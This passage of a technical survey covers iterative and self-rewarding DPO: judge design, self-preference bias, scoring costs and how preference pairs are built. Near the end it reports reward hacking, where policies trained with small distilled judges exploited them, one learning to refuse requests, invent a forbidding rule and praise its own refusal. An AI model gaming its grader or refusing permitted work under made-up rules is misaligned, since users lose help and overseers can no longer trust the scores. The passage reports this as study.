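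Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers from both ends. The current policy and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current policy scores them all. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the initial model's worst becomes the rejected one if it scores below the current policy's worst. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current policy then trains on the improved pairs.

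Each round contains two DPO runs, so two rounds use about as much compute as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the benchmark's judge.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Self-rewarding, 4 rounds | Temporal, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
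| Qwen 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing either way, perhaps because it judges too poorly. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. With these and no future model, four rounds gave 25.7%. This is surprising, because comparisons with answers the policy no longer writes should teach it little. After so few rounds, the policy may still be close enough to the initial model for these comparisons to be useful.

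### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the policy to answer better but doesn't directly train it to judge better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training pairs made of judgments. The policy, which starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to a prompt and grades each one 11 times. The method then selects the answer whose grades vary most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", compares the written judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately. An Elo-style fit ranks the judgments, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. The first two of the four rounds included these judgment pairs.

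The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 35.5% with the same length control, so the gains in this line of work don't come only from longer answers.

Whether the meta-judge improved the judging is less clear. On 170 answer pairs that GPT-4 had ordered consistently, the untrained model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time, the final self-rewarding model 53.0% and the final meta-rewarding model 57.4%. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost 4 points. When each model instead picked its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to compare, the final models from both methods agreed with GPT-4 about 64.5% of the time.

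The meta-judge also became biased toward high grades. Before training, it preferred the judgment with the higher grade in 63% of comparisons where the grades differed. After one round, it did so in 98%. The judge learned to give higher grades, and its average on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The method was meant to keep the judge useful, but it left little of the scale for separating better answers from worse ones. The judge preserved some distinctions near the top by giving grades such as 4.75, against its instructions.

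### Mistakes that return as training data

In a self-rewarding loop, each mistaken preference trains the same model that will judge the next round. An outside judge's errors can also train the policy toward worse responses, but training the policy doesn't change the judge.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case, where the policy's implicit reward determines the labels. The chosen answer is then always the one whose probability earlier training had raised more, relative to the reference model. Every label matches the policy's existing preference, so DPO can only strengthen it.

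CREAM weakens the labels that look unreliable. The current model and the model from the previous round both rank the candidates, and the agreement between their rankings gives a consistency rate $C$. The loss then mixes both possible orders of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y \succ y') + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y' \succ y)$$

At the start of a round, when the reference is a copy of the policy, the two terms have opposing gradients, which leaves a net weight of $C - 0.5$. Full agreement ($C = 1$) gives the usual weight of 0.5, a consistency of 0.75 halves the update, and a consistency of 0.5 cancels it. Training on a pair also stops once the policy's own preference probability reaches $C$, whereas plain DPO keeps pushing it towards 1.

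In experiments on models of about 7 billion parameters, CREAM improved both ranking consistency and benchmark performance. But consistency is only a proxy for accuracy. Two successive versions of one model probably share most of their errors, and if both overrate long answers, their rankings agree and CREAM does not reduce the bias.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a loop that scores each answer by its log-probability under the current policy. If training fitted its target exactly, and ignoring the scale factor, each round would square the policy's probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. A policy that gives two answers 60% and 40% would move to 69% and 31%, then to 84% and 16%. Self-scoring can therefore help if the likelier answer is usually the better one, but if the 40% answer was right, the policy becomes more certain of the wrong answer each round.

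*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested five scores computed from the policy's own outputs or probabilities, using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It concludes that careful tuning cannot keep such rewards from eventually collapsing. Rewarding an answer's probability made answers ever shorter, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two scores that reward low entropy, meaning high certainty about each token, led to repetition. Majority voting over sampled answers and a score called self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data. A few rounds of DPO with written grades apply less optimization pressure, so these failures may take longer to appear there.

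### The implicit reward as a scorer

A policy that has been through DPO can also score answers with its own implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to rank 16 candidates per prompt in a method called DICE. In round $t$ the score is

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

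Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference from its last DPO run, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. The older model is needed because comparing the policy with itself would give every answer a log-ratio of zero.

Scoring needs no generated text and no new reward model. Sampling already produces the probabilities under the current policy, so the extra work is one forward pass per candidate through the older model. This takes almost no compute compared with a judge that writes out its reasoning, but about as much as a reward model of equal size. The method mainly saves the training and labels that a new reward model would need.

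The last term corrects for length. Without it, chosen answers in the Zephyr-7B experiment were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The team searched for the $\alpha$ that brought this difference closest to zero, which requires rebuilding the pairs but not retraining the policy. With $\alpha = 0.023$, the difference was −21 characters, and the length-controlled win rate after one round rose from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling $\alpha$ lowered the win rate to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

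Chen and colleagues also mixed in some of the original preference pairs and compared DICE with a loop in which the policy graded its own answers from 0 to 5. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy and scorer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, written grades | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
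| Llama-3-8B, written grades | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |

The old pairs explain little of the advantage, since the Llama policy reached 26.9% without them. Coarse grades may explain more, because they often fail to distinguish between good answers. The implicit reward also did better on Arena-Hard, graded by a Mistral model, with 39.1% to 28.0% after two rounds. Results with both scorers worsened in the third round, possibly because every round reused the same prompts.

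The comparison with reward models is weaker. On 500 pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for an external one trained on 555,000 pairs. But the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, where each pair holds the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked highest and lowest. The test therefore favoured the implicit reward, which already separated these pairs clearly. The results of Zhang and colleagues favoured the separate reward model.

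DICE also depends indirectly on outside feedback. Both starting policies had learned from UltraFeedback, whose grades came from GPT-4, so the implicit reward carries GPT-4's preferences into later rounds.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists Panickssery and colleagues (2024) among the studies that tested for it. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't separate bias from quality, because that answer may be better.

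*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, avoids this problem by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. If a judge puts its answer first and the others put it second on average, that one-place difference counts as bias. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Position in the prompt and generous scoring did not explain the effect, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection.

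This measure still depends on the outside judges being right. Tasks with checkable answers, unlike the condolence notes, allow a firmer test, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one is clearly mistaken.

The evidence that judges favor related models is less settled. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the judges it tested, which read images as well as text, though it was fairly low in GPT-4o. Among judges built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores for how one model rated another were positive, which suggests a family bias. But if the signs were coin tosses, at least 9 would be positive about 7% of the time.

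*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a different relation, between a judge and a "student" model trained on data from the judge or a related model. Each judge favoured its own student, and the bias was stronger for smaller students. The bias was also hard to detect on subjective questions, where nobody can check which answer is better. A policy trained on a judge's preferences may become a similar kind of student, although in DPO it learns from the judge's choices and not from text the judge wrote.

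Self-preference does less direct harm inside a DPO loop than these results might suggest. When the policy writes all the candidates, a fixed bonus for its own style goes to both answers in a pair and cancels. The bonus doesn't cancel when the candidates come from different models. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, for example, the judge might mark down the initial model's answers partly because they are less familiar. Some of the work cited in *Who Judges Matters* links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If predictability is the cause, a policy judging its own candidates would favour the most predictable ones, which would make its answers more uniform.

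### Is a judge from another family better?

A judge from another family is less likely to share the policy's errors, but it also has to be accurate. Wang and colleagues reran their Temporal Self-Rewarding comparison with AutoJ, a separate judge model, instead of the policy as the judge. In ordinary self-rewarding, the 13-billion-parameter AutoJ raised the best raw win rate from 19.7% to 28.9% but the best length-controlled rate only from 19.9% to 21.4%, so much of the apparent advantage may come from longer answers. With the temporal method, the policy's own grades gave the better length-controlled result, 27.9% against 26.6%. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, a 34-billion-parameter external reward model gave 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for the policy's own grades, perhaps because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

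None of these experiments compares equally accurate judges from the policy's own family and from another family. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, reward models built on the same base as the policy did better, though a trained reward model may depend on that match more than a prompted judge does. It is reasonable to choose a judge first for its accuracy on the policy's own candidates, and to prefer one from another family when two are about equally accurate. Preference leakage is another reason to pick a benchmark judge that is related to neither the policy nor the training judge.

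## What scoring costs inside the loop

A policy that grades its own candidates saves the memory needed for a second model, but it still has to read every candidate and often write a justification. Scoring can take less time than sampling the answers, or thirty times as long as the DPO training that follows, depending on the scorer.

### Calls per prompt

| Scoring method | Calls for K candidates | K = 8 |
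|---|---|---|
| Checker, reward model or pointwise judge | $K$ | 8 |
| Pointwise judge, $n$ sampled grades per candidate | $Kn$ | $8n$ |
| Pairwise judge, all pairs in both orders | $K(K-1)$ | 56 |
| Pairwise judge, best and worst only, in both orders | $2(3K/2 - 2)$ | 20 |

The last row uses a shortcut for even K. With eight candidates, the judge first compares them in four separate pairs. The best candidate must be among the four winners and the worst among the four losers. Three more comparisons between winners find the best, and three between losers find the worst. That makes 10 comparisons, or 20 calls, which is enough for best-against-worst pairing.

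The shortcut is reliable only if the verdicts are transitive. In the condolence example, the verdicts on A, B and C formed a cycle, and D was the weakest note. In a knockout tournament among the four, the winner is always whichever note met D in the first round, provided C gets past its tie with D. A cycle among middling candidates doesn't change the winner if one candidate beats all the others, because that candidate wins under any draw.

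### The arithmetic of one round

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a round has 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, and the policy writes eight answers of 500 tokens to each prompt. A reward model with 8 billion parameters then reads 700 tokens for each of 80,000 answers:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 700 \times 80{,}000 \approx 9 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

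A reward model the same size as the 8-billion-parameter policy accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in a round. Scoring the answers takes about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and sampling them takes roughly as many, since similar numbers of tokens pass through a network of the same size. DPO training also takes about $9 \times 10^{17}$. It uses only two of every eight answers, but training on an answer takes about three times as much computation as reading it, and the reference model reads it once more.

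Scoring takes a larger share of the loop's compute when the judge has 70 billion parameters. Suppose that for pointwise judging, the judge reads the prompt, one answer and a 200-token rubric, then writes a 100-token justification, for a total of 1,000 tokens per call. For pairwise judging, it reads the prompt, both answers and 200 tokens of instructions, then writes 500 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 1,900 tokens per call.

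| Scorer | Calls | Operations | Compared with sampling and training together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B reward model | 80,000 | $9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.5 times |
| 70B judge, pointwise | 80,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 6 times |
| 70B judge, pairwise, best and worst only | 200,000 | $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 30 times |
| 70B judge, pairwise, all pairs in both orders | 560,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 83 times |

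These figures assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. The open model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). As the pointwise judge in this example, it would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, slightly fewer than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Comparing all pairs in both orders would take $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The judge's total size still determines how much memory it needs.

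### Why written tokens take longer

The operation counts treat all tokens alike, but a token the judge writes takes much longer than one it reads. A GPU can process a whole prompt in one pass, so it loads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to every token. Each token the judge writes depends on the ones before it, so it needs a separate pass that loads the weights again.

An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. Writing one token with two-byte weights requires only about one operation per byte, so a GPU that writes a single verdict spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Serving software reduces this waste by writing many verdicts at once, so that they share each load of the weights. But every unfinished verdict takes up memory, which limits how many can be in progress, and when only the last few long ones remain, few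 verdicts share each load.

A reward model generates no text, so it scores candidates faster than a policy of the same size can sample them, even though the two tasks take a similar number of operations. The speed of LLM judges varies more. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its judge runs 12 to 13 times faster in a fast mode than in its full mode, with only a marginal loss of quality.

### Measured times

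*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) timed a large judge in single-round DPO. The prompts came from a collection of about 130,000 user instructions, and the policy wrote two answers to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then graded each answer from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist made for that prompt. Several sampled grades were averaged for each item to reduce noise.

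| Grades sampled per item | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on eight H100s | 32 | 40 | 72 | 92 |

DPO training took about 3 hours on the same kind of machine, so grading took between 11 and 31 times as long. At 25 grades per item, grading for three rounds would take the machine more than 11 days.

The time grew more slowly than the number of grades, probably because the judge can process a prompt once and sample all its grades from that pass. The formula $Kn$ therefore overstates the time needed for repeated grades when the judge writes only a number. Using 5 grades instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but made the gains on difficult constraints less consistent.

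A small judge can also use a lot of compute if it reasons at length. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with eight answers per prompt. Their reasoning judges were no larger than the policies, yet they occupied four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, as many as policy training did. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so judging used roughly 3,800 GPU-hours. Switching to pairwise judging made training about six times slower on the same hardware.

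The gpt-oss-120b judge needed less compute. It fit on a single H100, and the GRPO run that used it took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs for standard GRPO. That is 33% more time and 66% more GPU-hours.

The number of judge calls can be a poor guide to the time taken. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Tournament-GRPO*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored eight reports per prompt in several ways, judging each pair in only one order.

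| Judging method | Calls per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five variants) | 8 | 11.5 h |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 h |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h |

A single knockout used fewer calls than pointwise grading, but training took five times as long. Each further knockout added only 3 to 5 hours. Part of the delay may come from longer prompts, since each call contains two reports, and part from each knockout round waiting for the one before. But comparing all pairs was even slower, though it involves no such waiting, so these explanations are incomplete. Yang and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. A team can time a few hundred prompts on its own hardware before it commits to a method.

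The whole loop takes far less time with a small reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for one-pass DPO.

### Paying by the token

API providers charge separately for a judge's input and output tokens, and output tokens usually cost more. In the worked example, pointwise judging uses 72 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens, while pairwise judging of all pairs in both orders uses 784 million and 280 million. At illustrative prices of \$1 per million input tokens and \$5 per million output tokens, a round would cost \$112 with pointwise judging and \$2,184 with all pairs. Finding only the best and worst responses would cost \$780.

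Written reasoning makes up nearly two-thirds of the all-pairs bill, so asking for only a verdict would save more than shortening the instructions. Some providers also charge less for batches they can process later. Iterative DPO can use this discount more easily than fully online training because it needs the scores only once a round.

### What a checker costs

A checker needs no GPU, and matching a short answer takes a fraction of a second. Unit tests can take much longer. If a test suite runs for 30 seconds, then 80,000 candidate programs need 667 hours of processor time, or more than 10 hours on 64 isolated environments running in parallel. Starting each environment and installing the project's dependencies adds more time. Programs that never finish take the longest, since each one runs until the time limit. If 5% of the candidates loop forever and the limit is 60 seconds, they alone take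 67 hours of processor time.

Stopping at the first failed test saves time without changing the pass-or-fail result. The share of tests a failing program would have passed is then unknown, but the builder uses that figure only if it ranks the failures.

Preparing tests and reference answers can take more compute than running the checker. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* built reference answers for graduate-level problems whose solutions are equations, matrices or other expressions. For each problem, gpt-oss-120b wrote eight solutions and then checked every pair of final answers for equivalence. An answer became the reference if at least five of the eight solutions agreed on it. The dataset has 248,748 problems, which implies at least about 2 million solutions and, at 28 pairs per problem, about 7 million equivalence checks. Agreement among samples from one model doesn't guarantee that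 the answer is correct.

Human review is harder to scale. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took more than 800 individual reviews to find the faults in existing tests. But a team pays for this preparation only once and can reuse the tests and answers in every round, whereas it pays for a judge each time the policy writes new candidates.

### Making fewer comparisons

Several tournament formats reduce the number of pairwise comparisons. The table gives the calls for eight candidates, with every pair judged in both orders.

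| Format | Calls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random separate pairs | 8 | Any ranking beyond each pair |
| Single knockout | 14 | The worst candidate |
| Pivot | 14 | Direct comparisons between the other candidates |
| Best-and-worst search | 20 | The order of the middle six |
| Swiss system | 24 | Some direct comparisons |
| Seeded knockout | 28 | Some direct comparisons |
| All pairs | 56 | Nothing |

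*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses random separate pairs in reinforcement learning. In DPO, each consistent verdict could directly become a training pair, for up to four pairs per prompt. But two random candidates are usually closer in quality than the best and the worst, so the judge would put more of these pairs in the wrong order.

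A knockout tournament among $K$ candidates needs $K-1$ comparisons in about $\log_2 K$ rounds, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that it works well for picking the best of many answers. The first round eliminates half the candidates, including the second-best if it is paired with the best. This matters in GRPO, which uses every candidate's reward, but not in DPO that pairs the best candidate with the worst.

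*ArenaRL* (2026) compares five formats for ranking answers in GRPO, using all-pairs judging as the standard for the other four. One format compares each answer with a pivot, which is an answer the policy generates without randomness. This shows how far each answer exceeds the pivot but blurs small differences between the other answers. A seeded knockout uses the pivot comparisons to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds. A Swiss tournament pairs answers with equal records for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates none. Double elimination removes an answer after two losses, and *ArenaRL* found that without good seeding it ranked answers less accurately than the seeded knockout.

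The best-and-worst search seems the natural choice for DPO because it finds both answers the pair needs with fewer calls than the Swiss or seeded formats. Those formats retain more information about the middle of the ranking, but the pair builder would discard most of it.

### Scoring while the policy is still sampling

A pointwise judge or reward model can score each answer as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still answering other prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that all the prompts between two refreshes of the sampling model can be processed in parallel, because their answers come from the same weights. Overlapping scoring with generation therefore doesn't lower the quality of the pairs within a round.

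Pairwise judging fits this arrangement less well, because a comparison needs two finished answers and the longest answer delays all of its comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) solves this with a live tournament that assigns each answer opponents as soon as it is finished. The number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of answers instead of quadratically. Because the answers have different opponents, the method ranks them with a Bradley-Terry fit instead of raw win rates.

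Overlapping scoring with training is riskier because the policy has to write the next round's candidates before the current round has finished training, so those candidates come from an older policy. The saving may also be small. In the checklist experiment with 25 grades per item, running all 3 hours of training during the 92 hours of grading would shorten a round by only 3%. When the judge takes most of the time, the team needs more GPUs or a judge that uses less compute.

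### Using a cheap scorer first

In a cascade, one scorer examines every candidate, and a second that needs more compute examines only some of them. Suppose the reward model in the worked example scores all eight candidates, then the 70-billion-parameter judge compares the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other, in both orders. This takes four judge calls per prompt instead of 56, and about $1.15 \times 10^{19}$ operations in total, roughly as many as pointwise judging. The judge can correct the reward model's final choices only among those four candidates, so it cannot select an excellent answer that the reward model ranked fifth.

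Running a checker first can also reduce the number of comparisons a judge makes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides a software agent's attempts into passes and failures, and the judge compares attempts only within each group. If four of eight attempts pass, the judge makes 12 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Groups of five or more use a Swiss-style schedule, which skips some pairs. The saving depends on trusting the checker, since an attempt that passes wrongly ranks above every failure, even if the judge would have ranked it lower.

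Deciding which cases need the expensive scorer is difficult. *PoQ-Judge* (2026) tested a three-stage cascade for checking the quality of answers in decentralised networks, outside DPO. With a small budget, nearly all evaluations stopped at the first stage. This saved 72% of the cost, but the scores correlated only about 0.51 with the true quality, which may be enough to discard gibberish but hardly enough to choose between two good answers. With a larger budget, most evaluations went on to the full judge and the saving fell to 15.7%. The rule for passing cases on always skipped the lightweight judge in the middle.

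### Distilling the judge

A team can have a large judge label some answers and then train a smaller scorer to reproduce its verdicts. *DecomposeRL* (2026) did this for a model that verifies factual claims, replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight judges of 400 million parameters each. A GRPO run then took 48 GPU-hours instead of 240. Training the small judges took another 24, so the change saved GPU time even on the first run. The policy's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on the main tests and by about a point on two tests outside the training domain.

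Small judges may work less well for open-ended requests. Liu and colleagues distilled gpt-oss-120b into smaller judges and used the large model to evaluate the policies trained with them. When the small judges graded without reasoning, the policies eventually earned top grades from them while the large judge's grades fell. Larger versions of these judges delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

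Training with small judges that had learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning produced policies that both judges graded highly but that were no more helpful. One policy learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. Even the large judge graded these refusals highly. These runs lasted hundreds of GRPO steps, and a few rounds of DPO may put less pressure on the judge.

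Agreement with the large judge did not predict which small judges would fail in this way. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, higher than the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. Shortening the reasoning from about 980 tokens to 43 lowered agreement from 89.3 to 79.9, and policies learned to exploit the judge sooner.

Zhang and colleagues' distillation method trains offline on a reward model's preference probabilities, so it avoids repeated scoring. It closed only about half the gap to iterative DPO but took 42% less time (1.55 hours).

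### Sampling fewer candidates

Reducing K from eight to four halves the compute for sampling and pointwise scoring, and cuts all-pairs judging from 56 calls to 12. If candidate quality is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst candidates falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 2.1. The two answers in each pair then differ somewhat less in quality, and the chosen answer is slightly worse on average.

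With a checker and a 10% pass rate, sampling four candidates per prompt instead of eight also lowers the share of prompts that give a pair, from 57% to 34%. But a team with plenty of prompts can spread the same 80,000 samples over 20,000 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 6,900 prompts would then give a pair instead of 5,700. Sampling many candidates per prompt is therefore most worthwhile when prompts with reliable tests or reference answers are scarce.

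## Turning scores into preference pairs

Eight scored candidates contain 28 possible pairs, and the pair builder usually keeps only one. Which pair it keeps affects how well the trained policy performs. When *Finding the Sweet Spot* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different pairs drawn from the same candidates and scored by the same reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from at most 34.6% to about 48%.

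### The common rules

| Rule | Scorer it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Reward model, or a judge with fine-grained scores | Magnifies whatever the scorer overrates |
| Random pass against random fail | Checker | Ignores differences among the passing answers |
| All pass-fail combinations | Checker, when few prompts give a pair | One false pass can spoil many pairs |
| Minimum margin | Reward model or judge with noisy scores | Loses prompts whose candidates are close |
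| Rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean | Reward model, with dozens of candidates | Needs many samples per prompt |

With a checker, drawing one passing and one failing answer at random gives every usable prompt the same weight. Pairing every pass with every fail gives more training data from the same samples, but spreads it unevenly across prompts. With eight answers per prompt, a prompt with four passes supplies 16 pairs, while a prompt with one pass supplies seven.

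All seven of those pairs have the same chosen answer, so if the checker passed it by mistake, the prompt contributes seven uninformative pairs instead of one. A checker's false passes do the most damage on hard prompts. A cap on pairs per prompt, such as the 10 that Pang and colleagues used, limits how many uninformative pairs one false pass can create.

### How bad the rejected answer should be

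The usual rule for reward models is to pair the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. Sampling more candidates yields a better best answer, but it did not reliably improve the trained policies in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. The paper tested four policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM to score between 5 and 200 candidates per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse as the number of candidates rose, and the other policies fluctuated or eventually declined.

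To find the cause, the researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each policy, they made a separate training set from each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing the same chosen answer with one just a standard deviation lower gave the 34.6%.

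Training on best-against-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so obviously broken that the policy learns little from avoiding it.

The paper's final recipe uses the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all $n$ as the chosen one. With 400 samples, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best sample with the worst. The difference was smaller on Arena-Hard, at 37.3% compared with 34.5%.

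Most iterative loops sample too few candidates for this to matter. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 5 answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 8 is 1.4 below, and it takes about 30 answers to reach 2. The recipe's "worst of 5" is much closer to the mean than the position that did best in the experiment, which suggests the exact position matters less than avoiding the extreme. A team that samples eight candidates can keep pairing the best answer with the worst. The experiments also covered only one round of DPO.

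### How selection enlarges a bias

Suppose a scorer overrates long answers, so that

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

where quality and length are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. An answer that scores one point higher than another is on average $1/1.25 = 0.8$ better in quality and $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$ longer, both in standard deviations. The expected gap in score between the best and worst candidates is 1.26 for two candidates and 3.18 for eight, which gives the following pairs:

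| | $K = 2$ | $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality gap | 1.01 | 2.55 |
| Average length gap | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is better | 85% | over 99% |
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | 65% | 83% |

Sampling more candidates increases both gaps in the same proportion. The chosen answer is now better in almost every pair, so this scorer would pass an audit that checks only for that. But the chosen answer is also longer in five out of every six pairs, and DPO raises the probability of whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including length.

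*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how much DPO can amplify a small, consistent difference in style. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three such sections and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three sections, the average hardly changed (6.1). The policy had learned the direction of the difference and far exceeded anything in the training data. A length bias of half a standard deviation could grow in the same way, although real pairs also differ in quality, which gives the policy something else to learn.

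### What noise does to the margin

Random error in the scores, by contrast, exaggerates the gap between the best and worst candidates. Suppose the score is quality plus noise, and the noise has the same variance as quality. On average, half of any gap in score then reflects a real difference in quality. With eight candidates, the highest and lowest scorers differ on average by 4.0 standard deviations of quality in score but only 2.0 in quality, because the top score usually reflects favorable noise as well as high quality. If a judge's noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging four grades per candidate raises the real share of the gap from a half to four-fifths.

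A minimum margin removes the pairs that noise has most probably put in the wrong order. In this example, a pair whose scores differ by $g$ is correctly ordered with probability $\Phi(g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Observed gap $g$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered | 60% | 69% | 84% | 93% |

However, a margin filter doesn't reduce bias. With the length-biased scorer above, the chosen answer is on average 0.4 standard deviations longer than the rejected one when the score gap is 1, and 1.2 standard deviations longer when the gap is 3. A stricter filter therefore leaves pairs that are less noisy but differ more in length.

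Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a recent recipe with several such filters. LLM-jp-4 is a family of Japanese language models that reason before answering. For each prompt, the policy wrote four candidates, and gpt-oss-120b graded them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on a set of safety prompts. The builder then worked as follows:

1. The highest grade had to be above 6 for helpfulness or above 3 for safety, so that a poor answer could not become the chosen one merely by beating worse ones.
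2. The highest and lowest grades had to differ by at least 2 for helpfulness or 1 for safety.
3. If several answers shared the top grade, the builder picked one of them at random. If several shared the lowest, it picked up to two as rejected answers, which could give two pairs.
4. It dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the larger one. The recipe suits a pointwise judge with coarse grades because it handles ties explicitly. However, it was used for a single stage of DPO, and no comparison isolates the effect of any one filter, so its settings are reasonable but unproven.

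### Controlling length

A builder can correct for length before it picks the pair, by subtracting a penalty from each score:

$$s'(y) = s(y) - \lambda \,\frac{|y| - \bar{\ell}}{\text{SD}(\ell)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ and $\text{SD}(\ell)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, $\lambda = 0.5$ removes the bias exactly, and the quality gap for eight candidates rises from 2.55 to 2.85. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reverses the bias, making chosen answers 1.27 standard deviations shorter than rejected ones.

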